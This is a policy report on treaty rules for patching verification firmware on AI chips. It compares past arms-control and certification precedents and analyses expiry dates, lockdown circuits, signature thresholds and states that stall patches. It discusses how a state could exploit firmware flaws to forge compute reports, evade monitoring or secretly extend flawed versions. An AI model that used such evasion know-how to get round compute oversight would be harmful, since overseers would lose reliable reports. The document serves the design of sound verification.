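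A narrow switch reveals more about the flaw than a broad one. If the switch rejects logs above a certain length, an attacker knows almost exactly where to look, but if it stops all merging, the attacker can only narrow the search to a large piece of code. Defenders in the cPanel case began with broad rules and replaced them with precise ones once they understood the flaw. But a broad switch disrupts normal work more. Without merging, the device could not certify any training run that used several chips.

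Two limits would make false alarms less useful to a dishonest state. The switches should only make a device stricter, so that nobody can invent a flaw to turn monitoring off. They should also expire after perhaps two weeks, because a rival could otherwise use one to stop a host's large training runs indefinitely. The order to turn on a switch also has to reach the devices, and if it is sent with a licence that lasts three months, it will arrive no faster than the patch.

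### A short review or a secret one?

Secrecy gives reviewers more time only if it keeps the daily risk of an attack low. Suppose a sealed facility keeps that risk at 5 percent, while an open review raises it to 25 percent, as in the model of five approvers. A two-week review in the facility leaves a 50 percent chance of exploitation before approval, while a two-day open review leaves 39 percent. If secrecy kept the daily risk at 1 percent, the chance over two weeks would fall to 13 percent, and the sealed facility would be safer. The PHP case suggests that 1 percent is optimistic for a flaw that several teams can find with AI, but a treaty device would have less code and fewer people searching it.

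The longer review should also catch more hidden changes. If reviewers miss half of them in two days and 30 percent in two weeks, the longer review cuts a doctored patch's chance of collecting four signatures from 19 percent to 3 percent, as before. With one patch in 20 doctored and a 5 percent hazard in the sealed facility, the longer review is worth its extra risk of exploitation only if a hidden change does at least 14 times as much harm as an exploited flaw. That is again plausible if the hidden change corrupts reports for years.

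States can reduce that harm by continuing the review after installation. They would turn on a restriction, open the patch to all approvers at once, decide within about two days and then spend several weeks on a full audit. If the audit found a hidden change, the states could replace the firmware. A blind spot would then last weeks instead of years, which may be too short to hide a large training run. The audit would come too late if the hidden change had already leaked an encryption key, so reviewers with only two days should first check every place where the patch affects keys or outgoing messages.

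## How have treaties and certification schemes handled changes to approved equipment?

Rival states have taken between nine weeks and four years to agree on changes to the tools they use to monitor each other. The shortest wait was for a vote on a list of chemical reference data, and the longest was for Open Skies Treaty members to write rules for digital cameras. Certifying commercial products can take just as long, but some regulators let vendors fix security flaws without waiting for approval. They can do this because a vendor normally wants the fix to work, but states that suspect a patch's author cannot assume this.

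### Digital cameras under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. It had 34 members until the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The aircraft may carry cameras with a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, and members check new cameras partly to make sure they stay within this limit.

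Under the Open Skies Treaty, a new kind of camera needs two approvals. The treaty's governing body, the Open Skies Consultative Commission, must agree on rules for that kind of sensor, and interested members then certify each model of aircraft that carries it. Both steps require consensus. In *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty*, Woolf (2019) told the US Congress that if any participant objects, the state that proposed the sensor cannot use it.

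The Open Skies rules for digital cameras took from 2006 to 2010, according to Spitzer's *Open Skies in Turbulence* (written in late 2011). Most of the reservations came from Russia. The specialists also had to start almost from nothing. According to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), their working group had been inactive for more than seven years when it restarted in 2005, and the aircraft still used black-and-white film and 1960s camera technology. In 2008 the group questioned seven camera makers. It then shared images from American test flights with all its members, and the commission adopted the main rule for digital cameras in May 2010. By then Kodak had stopped supplying two of its three films for Open Skies.

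The old cameras still worked, so the members lost little in those four years. Reviewers of verification firmware would have far less time. If they met only in emergencies, their group could fall apart between patches as the sensor group did.

Certifying a particular aircraft is faster. Annex D of the treaty, reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Open Skies Treaty*, sets out the steps:

1. The state that owns the aircraft announces a seven-day examination at least 60 days in advance.
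2. Other members have ten days to say whether they will take part.
3. At least 14 days before the examination, the owner sends the participants a description and photographs of each sensor.
4. Up to 40 experts, with no more than four from any state, examine the aircraft on the ground for at most 24 working hours.
5. The aircraft flies over a target made of black and white bars. The narrowest bar that the experts can pick out in the image gives the camera's resolution, and from that they work out the lowest height at which it may operate.
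6. The participants write a joint report. If they agree on it, the aircraft is certified. If they don't, it may not make observation flights until they settle the matter.

A state cannot prolong the examination by asking for more tests, and only states that take part in it can veto the report. But there is no deadline for resolving a disagreement over the report, and the aircraft stays on the ground until it is resolved. The delay is fairly harmless when the equipment is a camera, because the members only lose some flights. If the same rule applied to a security patch, a disagreement would leave the flaw unfixed.

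Annex D has no faster route for urgent changes. The notice and the examination together take 67 days. At the 5 percent daily hazard used in the model of five approvers, there is a 96 percent chance that somebody would exploit a flaw within that time.

The examination also tests what a camera does, and Annex D does not mention software. This made sense for film cameras in 1992, and the members adopted a separate decision on digital image processing in 2010. For verification firmware, a test modeled on the test flight could miss a blind spot that only unusual logs trigger.

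In practice, certification took longer than the minimum. According to UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*, Russia submitted the technical data for a digital camera on its Tu-154 aircraft on 22 February 2016, which began a certification period of at least 120 days. Russian Aviation reported on 28 June, 127 days after the submission, that experts from 22 states had confirmed the camera's compliance. Part of the extra time may come from steps the members added in 2006 for reviewing sensor data before a certification.

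Much of the work came before those 127 days. Russia's account in DefenseMirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights* describes about 300 tests over three years, with the results sent to all members. Fifty foreign experts then attended a preliminary certification in April, which Russia said had resolved every technical and procedural issue. Reviewers of an emergency patch would have no such preparation unless they already knew the rest of the firmware well.

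### The Tu-214ON and other political objections

Once Russia had the more modern cameras, the objections came from Washington. In April 2014 the House Armed Services Committee approved a bill to block money for certifying better sensors on Russian aircraft that fly over the United States, The Washington Times (2014) reported. About a month later, the State Department nevertheless certified a Russian digital camera for flights over Europe, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*. A state that must approve a change may therefore be divided over it, and its legislature may be able to block an approval that its technical experts support.

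The best-known dispute concerned the Tu-214ON, a newer Russian aircraft. Russia received the first of two in December 2013 but began the certification process only in May 2018, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights*. Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, gives the dates of what followed:

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
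| 11 September | The United States, alone among 23 participating states, declines to sign the certification document |
| 12 September | Russia complains that the American delegation gave no reasons and cited direct instructions from Washington |
| 18 September | A State Department official, Andrea Thompson, tells the Senate that the government had to consult more technical experts |
| 19 September | The United States informs the other members that it will certify the aircraft |
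| 24 September | It formally does so |

The objection was probably political. The members had already approved the same camera for two other Russian aircraft in 2016, and after the reversal a State Department official said that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements. Woolf describes worries in the Pentagon and intelligence agencies that better images would help Russia compensate for its weaker satellites. She also notes that the new cameras had to meet the same resolution limit as the old ones. The American experts may sincerely have wanted one last check, but the government never identified a fault.

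The refusal lasted 13 days and probably did the members little harm. Woolf connects it with the delay of that year's flights, but Reif reports that no flights had taken place all year and that an unspecified "impasse" in the commission was holding them up. The September refusal therefore cannot explain the months without flights before it. For a flaw with a 5 percent daily hazard of exploitation, leaving it unpatched for 13 more days would mean a 48 percent chance of exploitation.

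When every reviewer must consent, adding reviewers makes it more likely that a clean patch will be blocked. If each reviewer independently and wrongly rejected one clean patch in 20, a group of five would together block 23 percent of clean patches, and a group of 23 would block 69 percent. Approvals under Open Skies seem to have been blocked much less often than that. Three Russian certifications from 2014 to 2018 all ended in approval, most likely because the experts settled their doubts before the formal decision.

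A state can also block a decision for reasons unrelated to the equipment. Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, which had applied to join Open Skies in 2002. From January 2011 Turkey refused to accept any agenda for the commission that mentioned the application, and other members refused to leave it out. Spitzer reports that the commission held no regular decision-making session until October, when it assigned the flights for 2012 and extended its existing rules on certification methods. He expected the dispute to return and delay the certification of Russia's new aircraft.

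The need to extend those rules gave Turkey more leverage, because a state that blocks all decisions can do more harm when something is about to expire. A provisional patch that lapses without full ratification would give a blocking state the same leverage.

Open Skies is the closest of the arms control cases to k-of-n approval. Rivals examined a complicated device that one of them owned and would operate, and each participant had to agree. The largest difference is that nobody could use the wait for approval to attack the cameras. Secrecy also mattered less. Under Annex D, visiting experts may take measurements and keep their notes without any check by the owner, whereas notes on a firmware flaw could contain the exploit.

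### Instruments that the IAEA shares

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It sometimes shares measuring instruments with the inspected state or with Euratom, which runs the European Union's own nuclear inspections. Sharing saves the cost of a second instrument, but the IAEA warns in slides on "joint use" that an operator or government that can read the instrument's data directly may find it easier to get around the agency's checks.

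The agency therefore adds authentication, meaning measures to confirm that the data come from the genuine instrument and that nobody has altered them. It also carries out two vulnerability analyses, one when it authorises the instrument in general and one of the complete system as the partners will use it. An instrument that is secure by itself may be vulnerable once it shares a cable or a computer with the host's equipment. A patch could likewise pass every laboratory test and still create a vulnerability when the device connects to the host's chips.

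The Deputy Director General for Safeguards must approve each joint-use arrangement. In the terms used for firmware, this is k = 1. Because the only approver is an international official, no state can stall an arrangement by withholding a signature. The official can refuse on technical grounds or because authentication would cost too much.

When many states are involved, they often hand such decisions to an institution. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral treaties. They think a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The figures cover who carries out inspections, so they are only indirect evidence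 about who should approve equipment.

The United States and China might not accept one international official as the judge of a device that can read their AI models. An IAEA instrument in a civilian reactor, by contrast, measures material that the state has already declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, still sees important similarities between nuclear and AI verification, such as the need to protect sensitive information and counter well-resourced adversaries, and notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. States might first let an international body approve minor changes, such as corrections to how a device formats its reports, before trusting it with changes to the code that counts operations.

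### Chemical reference data

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors can identify an unknown chemical by comparing their measurements with reference data in the OPCW Central Analytical Database. Missing or wrong entries could lead them to overlook or misidentify a substance, so the database matters as much as the instruments.

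Specialists evaluate new entries before diplomats vote on them. In 2025, the specialists met on 9 and 10 April (OPCW, *Report of the Fifty-Ninth Meeting of the Validation Group*, 2025), and the OPCW's Director-General proposed a list of entries on 6 May. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, approved the list on 8 July, 63 days later (OPCW, *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals*, 2025). An entry that the specialists settled in April would have waited about three months for approval.

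Most of that time was spent waiting for the Council to meet. The Council approved the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Scheduled Chemicals* (2024) at its 105th session in March 2024. Its 109th session was in July 2025, so regular sessions came about every four months. The convention also lets the Council meet between sessions, which could allow urgent approvals, but the OPCW's additions of March 2024, October 2024 and July 2025 all went through regular sessions.

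The Council generally seeks consensus, but it can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Under that rule, 28 of the 41 members must approve a change, so blocking it would take 14 states instead of one. Members can also undo a change later. On the same day in July 2025, the Council took a decision on the OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025), which covered entries it had previously approved.

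The OPCW's members include adversaries, but its database is easier to check than firmware. A government that doubts an entry can measure the same chemical in its own laboratory, whereas no single measurement can establish that a patch contains no hidden change. The database also serves a field that changes slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the convention's 1997 inspection rules still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so rules for AI would need continuous revision.

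### When a patch makes a certified product uncertified

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and check signatures. A laboratory tests a module, and a government programme reviews the results and validates the version tested. If the maker then changes the code to fix a security flaw, the patched version may need to be validated again, while the flawed version keeps its certificate.

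SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier* says that a maker may finish a patch in a day, but recertification could take another two years. SafeLogic sells products for FIPS compliance, and its *FedRAMP and FIPS 140 Compliance Requirements* says only that updating a module takes months, so two years is probably an estimate for bad cases. The queue is long. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing for the current version of the standard.

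FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, had a 2025 policy that let cloud companies choose between two streams of software. One contains only validated versions, and the other, the update stream, includes the latest patches even if nobody has validated them yet. When a company cannot have a module that is both validated and free of known flaws, FedRAMP generally prefers the patched module. It reasons that the risks from known flaws can outweigh the benefit of validation, especially if an earlier version of the module passed validation.

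Module makers responded quickly. In August 2025, Bouncy Castle (2025), which develops a widely used cryptographic library, announced an update stream that would let customers install a fix as soon as it was available, provided the fix left the cryptographic functions unchanged.

FedRAMP has kept the approach but limited its scope. Under its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), launched in June, an update stream qualifies only if the original module has an active validation. A note added in October explains that a new algorithm does not count as an update to a validated module. In its preview of the rules, FedRAMP required one class of provider, Class D, to use either validated modules or their update streams.

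This limit stops a maker from using a security fix to introduce a new product, and treaty approvers could similarly require an emergency patch to stay within a declared scope. Such a limit would do little to stop a dishonest author, who would not announce a new algorithm and could weaken an existing one by changing a few characters. FedRAMP can accept this risk because a maker caught sabotaging its own module would lose its customers. But a government that doctored a treaty patch might gain years of false reports before anyone noticed.

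The queue also affected modules that needed no patch. All certificates under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026, while hundreds of replacements were still waiting for approval. FedRAMP advised companies either to switch early to a module still under review or to keep the historical one, and to record the choice as a risk in both cases. Verification firmware whose versions expire could have the same problem. If version 7 expires before four approvers have signed version 8, operators must run expired code, run unapproved code or switch the devices off.

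### Approving the patching process in advance

The European Commission established the EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme for digital products, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The scheme is based on Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. Ordinarily, a change to a certified product requires an evaluation of how the change affects the certificate. But a company can have its patch management process assessed when it first applies. The rules then allow it to apply patches under that process as part of keeping the certificate valid.

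In effect, the evaluator approves a process for making patches before any flaw is known. That process could cover how the company writes and tests a fix and how the product checks it before installation. States could likewise agree on the compiler, test programs and patch format for a treaty device years before an emergency, so that they would only have to review the patch's code when one occurred.

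A certified product can become less secure without changing, because attackers find new methods. The European Commission has provided for reassessment when this happens. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

Withdrawal of a certificate is a serious threat to a company that needs it to sell its product, but it would matter less to a state whose hidden change had already leaked an encryption key. A dishonest patch author could also follow every step of the agreed process and still hide a flaw.

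### Voting machines

In the United States, the federal Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems, and state officials decide which certified system to use and when to install a new version. The manufacturer sends a proposed change to an accredited test laboratory. If the laboratory considers the change minor, it forwards the proposal to the commission for final approval, according to a 2012 commission flowchart. If either the laboratory or the commission decides the change isn't minor, it counts as a modification and needs its own testing and certification.

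The U.S. Election Assistance Commission processes security patches to voting systems as engineering change orders, as it does replacements for obsolete hardware (*Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0*, 2023). Before the commission certifies a system, the test laboratory must deposit the source code, the file signatures, the finished program and a description of the computer set-up used to build it. Officials can then compare the software a machine is running with the deposited files, much as treaty inspectors would compare hashes.

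The 2012 flowchart also names a "Provisional, Pre-Election, Emergency Modification". The title alone contains a useful idea, a faster approval that is temporary and tied to a particular deadline. But an election has a fixed date after which officials can return to the normal procedure, while a flaw in verification firmware stays urgent until the last device has the fix.

Georgia's experience shows that a fix can remain uninstalled long after it is approved. The computer scientist J. Alex Halderman studied the state's Dominion voting machines in a laboratory for three months and found several flaws, which federal cybersecurity officials confirmed in 2022. The officials urged election offices to update, although The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that their review also found that standard security practices could address the flaws.

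In June 2023 a court unsealed Halderman's report. By then state officials had known of the flaws for more than two years, according to Cohen and Lyngaas of CNN, and a lawyer for the state had told the court that the patches would wait until after the 2024 presidential election. The State Election Board rejected a petition to speed up the update that same month (Georgia Recorder, 2023). Under this schedule, the machines would remain unpatched for almost 17 months after the flaws became public, including during the presidential election.

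Georgia officials told a meeting that updating the state's election system would take six to nine months, involve 30,000 machines and "would require us to fully rebuild the system", according to AP's *Georgia officials lay out obstacles to updating election system before 2024*. The state's elections director said in court that the new software would take about 20 minutes to load on each scanner and that Fulton County had over 1,000 scanners, *Ga. Elections Director Says Paper Ballots* (2024) reported.

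Testing, new hardware, transport and training must take up most of the six to nine months, because loading the software takes far less time. At 20 minutes each, ten workers could load it onto a thousand scanners (333 hours of work) in just over four working days. Even if all 30,000 machines took as long, 100 workers would need about 13 days. Likewise, a treaty that sped up only the signatures might not shorten the longest part of the delay.

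The state also disputed that the flaws were urgent. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Setting the Election Security Record Straight* called the risks in Halderman's report "theoretical and imaginary" and argued that existing safeguards covered them. The office's plan for 2024 included security "Health Checks" in all 159 counties (Georgia Secretary of State, 2023). The office agreed to try the new software first in five counties' municipal elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Election security at center of voting software debate following recommendations to update*.

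Some of this caution was reasonable, because a faulty update just before an election could disrupt the vote, and paper ballots and audits let officials detect some errors afterwards. But an operator that doesn't want to patch can always call a laboratory attack unrealistic. A host state could make the same argument about its verification devices, and it would know, as other states might not, whether it was planning the attack itself.

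### The cases side by side

Open Skies, the IAEA and the OPCW all serve states that may be adversaries. FIPS 140 and the EUCC involve regulators and vendors with broadly the same aim. Political rivals argue bitterly over voting machines, but the commission can certify a patch without approval from any of them. None of the six both requires approval from states that mistrust each other and has a confirmed way to install an urgent fix before those states agree.

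| Case | Who approves | Normal time | Urgent route | Later check | Real adversaries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies cameras | Every state that joins the examination | At least 67 days, about four months in practice | None in Annex D | Officials of the observed state join each flight | Yes |
| Shared IAEA instruments | One senior IAEA official | No confirmed figure | None confirmed | None confirmed | Yes, with the IAEA as a neutral party |
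| OPCW reference data | Executive Council of 41 states | At least nine weeks | Extra Council meetings, in principle | The Council can remove entries | Yes |
| FIPS 140 modules | US government validation programme | Months to two years, by a vendor's estimates | FedRAMP's update streams | The original module must keep an active validation | No |
| EUCC products | Certification body | No confirmed figure | Patches under a process assessed in advance | Reassessment, which can end in withdrawal | No |
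| US voting machines | Test laboratory and federal commission, then state officials choose when to install | Six to nine months for installation in Georgia | Provisional modification before an election, in the 2012 rules | Comparison with deposited files | Domestic rivals, without a vote on patches |

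## What happens if one state stalls or refuses to sign?

If every approver must sign a patch, one refusal leaves the flaw on every device. The consequences depend on whether the old firmware expires and who may extend it. If it never expires, a state that can exploit the flaw may keep doing so for as long as it withholds its signature. If it does expire, that state can threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. An extension removes this threat, but the devices keep running the flawed firmware.

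### Firmware with an expiry date

Aarne and Petrie work through these choices for devices that enforce an agreement's rules as well as report on them. Their basic scheme has four parts:

- Every approver must sign a new version, so k equals n. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one signature.
- Each version has an update lifetime of perhaps three months, which a clock inside the device measures. The first versions might last only a month, because new firmware is likely to have bugs that need quick fixes.
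- If the lifetime runs out before the operator installs a new version, the device locks down.
- Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

The expiry date makes operators install updates they would rather avoid. A remote command to switch off would not work, because a chip's owner can block any incoming message. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore recommends a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless fresh permission arrives. Ansari describes a proposal for a partial lockdown from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 percent of its normal performance.

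States would need extensions even if nobody stalled. Suppose someone discovers a flaw at a random point in a version's lifetime and the approvers receive the patch the same day. In the earlier model of five honest approvers, the fifth signature would arrive after the version expired 25 percent of the time with three-month lifetimes, and 68 percent of the time with one-month lifetimes.

A state may also be unable to sign because it has lost its private key. If all five states must sign, the loss has the same effect as a permanent refusal. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of such keys in several places.

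### A state that has broken its own devices

In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie raise, a state secretly finds a way to bypass its own verification devices, then withholds its signature when the other states try to fix the flaw. This lets it remain the only state not bound by the rules.

In the running example, state A can exploit the log-merging flaw in version 7. The other four approvers have signed version 8, but the treaty requires all five signatures. What A gains depends on what happens to version 7 and on whether A's exploit also defeats the lockdown.

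| What happens to version 7 | A can only forge readings | A can also prevent its devices from locking |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in force | A cheats while everyone's chips run | The same |
| It expires | Everyone's chips stop, including A's | Only A's chips keep running |
| The others extend it | A cheats until the extension ends | The same |

**Version 7 stays in force.** State A can train larger models than the agreement allows while its devices certify every run. But the other states have reviewed version 8, so they could probably exploit the flaw on their own devices too, perhaps within a day. That would reduce A's advantage, but it would also weaken the agreement because nobody could trust anyone's reports.

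**Version 7 expires.** If A's exploit only forges readings, A's chips stop along with everyone else's, and the outcome depends on which state can last longer without them. A state with few monitored chips, or with a secret stock of unmonitored ones, would have the advantage. If A can keep its devices from locking, its refusal to sign disables every rival's chips and leaves its own running. Aarne and Petrie consider this case particularly dangerous.

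Designers could make that outcome less likely by keeping the lock out of the firmware. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small circuits on each AI chip, each of which blocks some essential operation unless it has recently received a valid licence. A flaw in the log-merging code would not affect these circuits, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. But nobody can patch a circuit, so Petrie suggests using several different designs on each chip to prevent one mistake from opening all the locks.

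**The others extend version 7.** Everyone's chips keep running, and A loses its power to shut them down. But version 7 still contains the flaw, so A can go on cheating for another three months. The other states could grant two-week extensions instead, which would give them more chances to change course but also create more deadlines at which a late message could lock a data centre by accident.

An extension is usually the least bad of the three outcomes for the other states, since it gives them time for inspections or sanctions. Letting version 7 expire makes sense only if they are confident that A's chips will stop too, and they may have no way to check that in advance.

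A simple model by Aarne and Petrie shows why the power to block a repair could tempt a state to cheat in the first place. Two states cooperate, and each values the status quo at 1. If one defects, a race to develop AI begins, and the defector's expected payoff is:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after defecting first

They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the race might have a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Defecting then pays only if the chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent. Suppose an exploit alone gave a state a 65 percent chance. Its expected payoff would be 0.88, so it would do better to cooperate. If blocking the repair raised that chance to 80 percent, the payoff would be 1.08 and defecting would pay. (The 65 and 80 percent are invented, and the model counts losing the race as no better than a catastrophe,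 which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic.)

They conclude that the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make many key states reject devices that enforce rules. An agreement that uses devices only to verify compliance would probably be more stable, because if one side cheats, the other can stop complying at once without first having to break a lock on its chips. A state could still stall a patch for a device that only reports, but the others would lose reliable reports rather than the use of their chips.

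### When a monitoring mandate ran out

A single state can end monitoring if it can veto the renewal of an expiring mandate, as Russia did in March 2024. A panel of experts had been reporting on violations of UN sanctions against North Korea under a mandate that the Security Council had to renew regularly. Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate until 30 April 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Thirteen of the 15 members voted in favour and China abstained, the Associated Press (2024) reported. The sanctions remained in force, but the panel had to stop monitoring them.

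Russia's ambassador defended the veto by arguing that Western nations were trying to "strangle" North Korea and that the sanctions had proved irrelevant. A joint statement on the website of Japan's UN mission said that support for the panel had been unanimous for 14 years, and accused Russia of silencing reports on its own violations. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that the United States then looked for another way to monitor the sanctions.

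The monitoring mission that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran in Ukraine ended in much the same way. All 57 participating states had agreed to create it in 2014, and they had renewed it a year at a time, according to TASS. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, they failed to reach consensus on extending it. The OSCE (2022) announced four weeks later that it would close the mission, and its chairman blamed Russia's position. Russia's foreign ministry complained that the observers had come to look "blind and deaf".

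In both cases, monitoring that had been renewed many times ended because one state that stood to gain from less scrutiny withheld its consent. The main difference is that Russia lost no equipment when the mandates expired, whereas a state that let verification firmware expire would lose the use of its own chips, unless it had broken the lock. The prospect of that loss should deter some vetoes. The comparison would be closer if the devices only reported and never locked the chips.

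Short firmware lifetimes also give a state more chances to refuse. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year term, which the two sides could then agree to extend by five years. Firmware with a three-month lifetime would expire 60 times in 15 years. START also required a state to give six months' notice before withdrawing, whereas a state can withhold a signature without notice.

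### Who should be able to extend an old version?

Aarne and Petrie consider letting a single approver extend the current version. No state could then shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign, because any of them could extend version 7. But after all five approvers sign version 8, one of them could secretly sign an extension of version 7 for some of its own data centres. The devices there could not detect that version 8 exists. If version 8 closed a security hole, the state would have working devices with a flaw it knows how to exploit.

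Requiring more signatures makes a secret extension harder but a shutdown easier. If an extension needs m signatures from n approvers, any m states can extend in secret, and any n − m + 1 can cause a shutdown by refusing to sign. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other.

With three approvers and a majority rule, it takes two states to approve and two to block. Aarne and Petrie point out that two states could make demands of the third by threatening to let its devices lock. The threat is weaker if their own devices would lock too, so an extension should apply to every device or none. Otherwise, the two states could extend their own devices and let only the third state's lock.

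With five approvers and a majority rule, it takes three states to approve a patch and three to block it, so no single state can do either. But if three of the five belong to one alliance, that alliance can do either by itself. The number of independent blocs therefore matters more than the number of approvers.

### Preventing secret extensions

Remote attestation would show which devices had moved to version 8, and rollback protection would stop them from returning to an earlier version. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds ways to detect an operator who shows inspectors one version and runs another. A counter in the hardware could record each change of firmware, or inspectors could send queries at random times and require an answer before anyone could swap versions. These checks work only on devices that inspectors can reach. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could report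 some chips as lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. And if the flaw let a state steal attestation keys, its answers could not be trusted until the other states revoked those keys.

**Numbering every signature.** Each state could lock its private key inside a guarantee processor like those that monitor the AI chips. It would work like this:

1. The state asks its processor to sign version 8. The processor adds the next serial number and records what it has signed.
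2. The state then asks it to extend version 7 over the same period.
3. The processor finds that the two would conflict, and does not sign the extension.

Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and some look hard. If the signing processor has the same flaw as the monitoring devices, a state with an exploit may be able to erase the record. A backup copy of the key in a second processor would have its own record, so a state could sign version 8 with one processor and the extension with the other. But without a backup, one broken processor could block every future update.

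The transparency log described earlier might be simpler. If the log had to list extensions as well as new releases, the other states would see any extension one state signed and know which version to ask about at the next inspection.

### A fallback when firmware expires

An expired device could switch to a restrictive set of rules that nobody can revoke, which Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset, instead of locking completely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series as their report, describes two kinds of work these rules could allow. The first is any work on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, provided the group has little bandwidth to the outside. The second is specific tasks that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular AI model with particular safeguards.

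A refusal to sign would then do much less damage. Hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models while their governments argued about version 8, and the states might not need extensions. A fallback that allowed only small groups of chips could also avoid the flaw, because it might not need the log-merging code.

The fallback has to be permanent, because if one side could change it, the other could no longer rely on it. This means security flaws in the fallback would be impossible to patch without the users' cooperation, which Petrie and Aarne call a major downside. A state that found such a flaw would have a new reason to stall, because letting version 7 expire would move every device onto code that the state could break and nobody could reliably fix.

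Deciding what the fallback should allow is also difficult. A generous one leaves little for the agreement to control, while a very strict one is hardly better than a lockdown. Permanently approving a model is risky because people may discover dangerous capabilities in it years later. Aarne and Petrie expect the first devices to have no baseline ruleset because one is so hard to build. They also doubt that a major state would accept being confined to one indefinitely, since it could not develop frontier AI while confined.

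### For and against a veto

The main argument for requiring unanimity is that a majority could use an update against one state. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip used mostly by one country. The other states might impose it over a political disagreement, or to make that country share its technology. In principle, the firmware could forbid such updates in advance. But that would require a precise definition of an abusive rule and a bottom layer of code that was correct from the start and never changed, which, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is infeasible for early devices. For now, a state can reliably block a hostile update only if its approval is required.

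Some writers also value the veto because it guarantees consent. AI development could affect everyone, so perhaps it should continue only while all the major powers agree. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes time-limited licences as a "controllable pause button" for governments. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval for each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and either may withhold it. The treaty bans larger runs.

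Opponents see the same power as a means of coercion. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because many states would not accept a rival having that much leverage over them. Sharing the power among several governments might help, but Ansari found no detailed design for that. Aarne and Petrie note that requiring unanimity also tends to make safety rules looser as approvers are added, because a new restriction needs the consent of whichever approver worries least about the risk.

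The case for requiring unanimity depends on what the states are deciding. It is strong for new rules, because a veto leaves the old rules in place and only protects the vetoing state from a change. It is weak for extensions, where a veto stops everyone's chips and a majority should be enough. Security patches are harder, because a state that vetoes one keeps open a flaw it may be exploiting, but a dishonest author can hide a new rule inside a patch. A treaty could reasonably accept fewer signatures for a patch that fixes one flaw and stays within a declared scope, but major states will probably insist on a veto over anything larger.

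Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the veto to chips used for AI research and development, while chips that run existing models fall back on the baseline ruleset. That would protect hospitals from a diplomatic dispute, but they do not expect early devices to have the fallback it depends on.

### Telling an honest objection from obstruction

An approver that stays silent may be stalling or just slow. Suppose honest reviewers take ten days on average, as in the earlier model, and one approver in 50 secretly holds an exploit and never answers. After two weeks of silence, the chance that the silent state is stalling is only 8 percent, and after 30 days it is 29 percent. If honest reviewers took two days on average, the chance after two weeks would be 96 percent. A missed deadline is therefore much stronger evidence of stalling if the states have already paid for fast reviewers.

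A state that knows this will send an objection instead of staying silent, so the treaty also needs rules about what counts as one. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) contains a strict version, designed for groups of AI programs. An objection counts only if it names a concrete technical problem that others can check, and the number of rounds is limited. For a firmware patch, the objecting state could have to supply:

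- the function in version 8 that it considers faulty
- an input that makes the function misbehave, with the result it expected
- the change that would lead it to sign

The other states can run the objecting state's test input on their own copies within hours. If version 8 miscounts, the objection was right, whatever the motive. If nothing goes wrong, the objecting state has to explain why. A similar rule in the Tu-214ON dispute would have forced Washington to name a fault or admit that it had none.

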